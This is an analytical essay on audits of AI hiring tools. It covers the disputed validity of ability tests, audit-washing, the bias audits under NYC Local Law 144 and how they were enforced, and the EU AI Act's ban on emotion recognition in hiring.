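The figure for ability tests is the most disputed. Researchers can only rate the work of people who have the job. If the employer hired only high scorers, their scores will be close together, and the correlation between scores and job performance will be weaker than among all applicants. Earlier reviewers corrected for this and arrived at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues objected that about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired through the test. Their scores were not so close together, so the correction was too large. A later analysis of 153 samples from this century, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), put the figure lower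 still, at 0.22.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defended large corrections. Using older data from the US Employment Service, they gave corrected correlations ranging from 0.39 for unskilled jobs to 0.74 for professional and managerial ones. The uncorrected correlations were 0.13 and 0.32, so more than half of each figure comes from the correction. The correction relied on an estimate that scores varied about 50% more among applicants than among employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, repeated the calculation with newer studies of the same test and found a difference of only 6%. That seems a strong reply, but the argument continues. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*,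 called the revised ranking "flawed and misleading" because it compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others. Ones and Viswesvaran also joined Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The answer also depends on what counts as doing a job well. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, a 2023 commentary by Cucina and Hayes, cites US Army data in which ability tests had a validity of 0.65 for soldiers' measured proficiency but only 0.15 for ratings by supervisors and peers. This gap suggests that either the tests or the ratings miss much of what makes a good soldier.

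Nobody in this dispute puts the validity of ability tests at zero, which is the validity of a lottery. Someone who concluded from the tests' association with eugenics that they predict nothing would be wrong. But the studies covered older kinds of test and not pymetrics' games, so they don't vindicate pymetrics. Ones and Viswesvaran, the strongest defenders of ability tests in this dispute, wrote that games had "sparse supporting evidence" and that physiognomic analysis had none.

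The third premise is therefore well supported for tools that infer character from faces. For games, it was still unsettled in 2023. It looks weakest for coding tests like Codility's, which resemble work samples. Sackett and colleagues found that methods close to the job generally predict performance better than measures of general traits. This gives auditors a rough way to rank tools by how much proof to demand, which the emotion-detection example did not.

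### What the history is for

Sloane and colleagues want auditors to test a construct's validity even when its history is bad, and they allow that it may turn out to be "sound and necessary" for a hiring decision. They worry that if an audit tests only whether a tool measures its construct well, a good result would promote even a dubious construct. The history is supposed to stop auditors from taking the construct for granted while they test it.

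This answer is reasonable, but the history helps more with some tools than with others. Sackett and colleagues report that White test-takers score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black test-takers on ability tests, the largest gap for any method in their review. They also estimate that giving the ability test no weight in a combination of six methods would lower overall validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. An employer who knew this might well drop the test. The history of eugenics could lead an auditor to look for these figures, but so could a poor impact ratio. The history is more useful when a product is new, has no published studies, and passes its bias audit. An auditor who recognises an old claim in a new video tool can ask the vendor what has changed since the claim last failed.

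The authors admit that they filled in their example from public information and archival research, without the interviews and inspections that their own template recommends. They call the matrix "just that, a proposal", and say that future work should apply it in practice and find out whether it reduces harm. The stability audit tried one part of the approach, turning a vendor's assumption into a test, but didn't show whether a completed matrix changes what an employer buys or a vendor sells. Sloane's 2025 index of recruiting tools drew on nearly five years of research, which gives some idea of how much more work this approach takes than calculating an impact ratio, which requires three divisions.

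## Whether audits have legitimised unsound tools

The fourth premise, that a passed audit lends a tool credibility, is about how people react to audits. Goodman and Trehu raise the same worry in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022). They define "audit-washing" as using an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms, and they fear that such audits would create "a permission structure" around badly designed AI.

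One of their cases comes from privacy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles with a company over privacy violations, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Assessors compare a company with its own goals, so the company helps set the test.

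Their longest case fits the term less well. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and in July 2020 the auditors called some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. It may have ignored good advice, but it gained little credibility from the audit, which brought it hostile headlines.

In hiring, evidence of audit washing could take several forms. A vendor might claim more for an audit than the auditor found. An employer, an applicant or a regulator might trust a tool more than it deserves because of an audit. An audit might also help a tool sell better or stay in use longer. Overstated claims are the easiest to find, since vendors publish them. But they are weak evidence for the premise, because a claim can't legitimise a tool unless someone believes it.

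### What Local Law 144 requires

Most of the evidence about hiring comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer there may use a covered tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

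The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. As Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024), an employer whose audit reveals a biased tool has no duty under this law to stop using it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer doesn't have to show that the tool works, either. The closest requirement in the law is the notice to applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. An employer may therefore have to tell applicants that a tool measures their adaptability, without having to offer any evidence that it does.

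Many tools give applicants a score instead of passing or failing them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers choose their own cut-offs, which can produce a very different result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio is 0.25.

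Some auditors have criticised the city's measures too. Filippi and colleagues at the audit firm Holistic AI proposed replacements that, they argued, would better account for cut-offs and differences in how scores are spread. Hilliard and colleagues at the same firm discussed the shortcomings of the four-fifths rule in *Bias Audit Laws* (2024). These criticisms seem sound, but Holistic AI sells audits, so it would probably gain from a law that demanded more thorough ones and lose from a ban on the tools.

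### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the fullest study of the results. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose New York affiliate had opposed the original bill. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools for particular jobs.

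They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This is compatible with an earlier count of 386 ratios from 13 reports, in which 96% were above 0.8, because a single audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 of them would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios will come from small groups and mean little, although the law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

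Missing demographic data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how much including them could change the results.

For each group, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to it. They calculated the group's selection rate twice, once as if the tool had rejected all of these applicants and once as if it had selected them all. They then divided both rates by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged.

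Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate is 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate is 95 out of 150, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27. The published figure of 0.9 is consistent with any true ratio between these two.

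By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The authors acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.72. These figures show that some of the audits establish little, but they don't measure how many of the tools are biased.

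Even with complete data, an audit may reveal little about the employer that publishes it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and some of the results appeared to come from the same analyses.

An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. An audit of a tool from the company Landed used invented applicants whose scores came from a random-number function. With enough applicants scored at random, about half of every group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

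The HireVue audits come closer to what Sloane and her co-authors described. The firm DCI Consulting audited HireVue's scores for bias, including its measures of "agreeableness" and "emotional stability", and Citizens posted the results. The law required the audit to compare scores between groups, but not to include evidence that an applicant's answers reveal emotional stability. HireVue may have good evidence that they do.

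### What vendors and auditors claimed

Gerchick and colleagues give several examples of claims that went beyond the results. The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". As far as the researchers could tell, the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in each group or whether any data was missing. A dashboard for a tool from another vendor, Beamery, presented an audit that relied entirely on test data. It marked results in green, yellow or red, and every result was green.

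The auditing company BABL AI stated whether a tool had "passed" its standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any point. Its clients may have had good tools, or companies with bad ones may have kept their audits private or never asked for one.

Journalists also overestimated the law at first. In 2023 NBC News reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. This is some evidence that outsiders treat an audit as a guarantee. By 2024, though, headlines described a law that had "largely failed" and that "everyone ignores".

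All these claims are about bias. A vendor that exaggerates its tool's fairness has not claimed that the tool predicts anything, and the fourth premise requires somebody to draw that further conclusion. HireVue came closer to claiming it by promising further audits to affirm "efficacy", but nobody has shown that a customer concluded from this that the tool worked.

### How few employers published

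If audits made employers look good, employers should have been eager to publish them, but researchers have found few. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues, who had another year of audits to look for, found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

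The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no covered tool, or has posted the audit somewhere obscure.

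Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. A year of fines at the highest daily rate comes to $547,500 for one violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and an audit with a low ratio might help someone bring one. Employers with bad results therefore have the most reason to withhold them, which may partly explain why the published ratios look as good as they do.

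The low numbers count against the premise in the case of employers, most of whom seem to have seen more risk than benefit in a public audit. The law puts no duty on vendors, but some posted audits anyway, presumably because they expected this to help sales. An audit could help sales even if no customer took it as proof of quality, because a New York employer can't lawfully use a covered tool without one.

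A bias audit legitimises an unsound tool in the narrow sense that any audit that meets the rules, whatever its results, makes the tool lawful to use under this law. But employers could use the same tool with no audit before the law existed, so the law added a condition, though an undemanding one. To show that the law has helped unsound tools, someone would need evidence that employers use them more than they would have without it.

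None of this research was designed to test whether audits have legitimised unsound tools. Gerchick's team analysed documents, Wright's searched websites, and Groves's interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. The interviews do explain why the audits are thin. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and had no mandate beyond producing the report. Some of the interviewers had submitted comments on the city's draft rules. A more direct test would be to describe the same doubtful tool to two groups of hiring managers, mention a bias audit to only one group, and ask both groups whether they think the tool works and whether they would buy it.

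### What the regulator did with the audits

The best evidence of misplaced trust concerns the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but it was hard to make one. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They write for DCI Consulting, which audited HireVue's scores and advertises its audit services at the end of the article.

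The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, taking their names from lists compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of them about the auditor's independence or the data and methods. The department had not used its own formal procedures for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

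When officials accept defective audits, the result is fairly close to the "bureaucratic shield" that Sloane and her co-authors feared. But the officials were checking whether the paperwork met the law, and their mistakes don't show that they believed in the tools. The 17 violations are also only potential ones, so no one has established that the companies broke the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more carefully and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written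 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department has since changed its leadership and tone. Its commissioner in 2026, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive investigations from a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advised them to list the automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but they would not test whether the tools are valid unless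 the city also changed the rules.

### Banning a tool instead

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Guidelines the European Commission published that month treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

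The legislators' reasons resemble those of Sloane and her co-authors. The Act's preamble raises doubts about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The ban applies even if a vendor shows that its system misreads men and women equally often.

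The Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice, but not from written text. A system that infers anger from an applicant's expression is illegal, while one that infers it from a transcript of the same interview is not, even if it works no better. The imaginary video tool that rates how trustworthy candidates are would be illegal if it worked by detecting their emotions. If it scored them from the video without that step, its vendor could argue that trustworthiness is a character trait and not an emotion. The examples of emotions in the preamble, such as happiness, anger and contempt, include no character traits.

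Personality scores drawn from resumes, and games marketed as measures of ability, also fall outside the ban. The Act generally treats such recruitment tools as high-risk, and it requires makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are, which Local Law 144 does not. But a maker could meet this requirement by reporting how well its tool predicts managers' ratings, even though those ratings are flawed.
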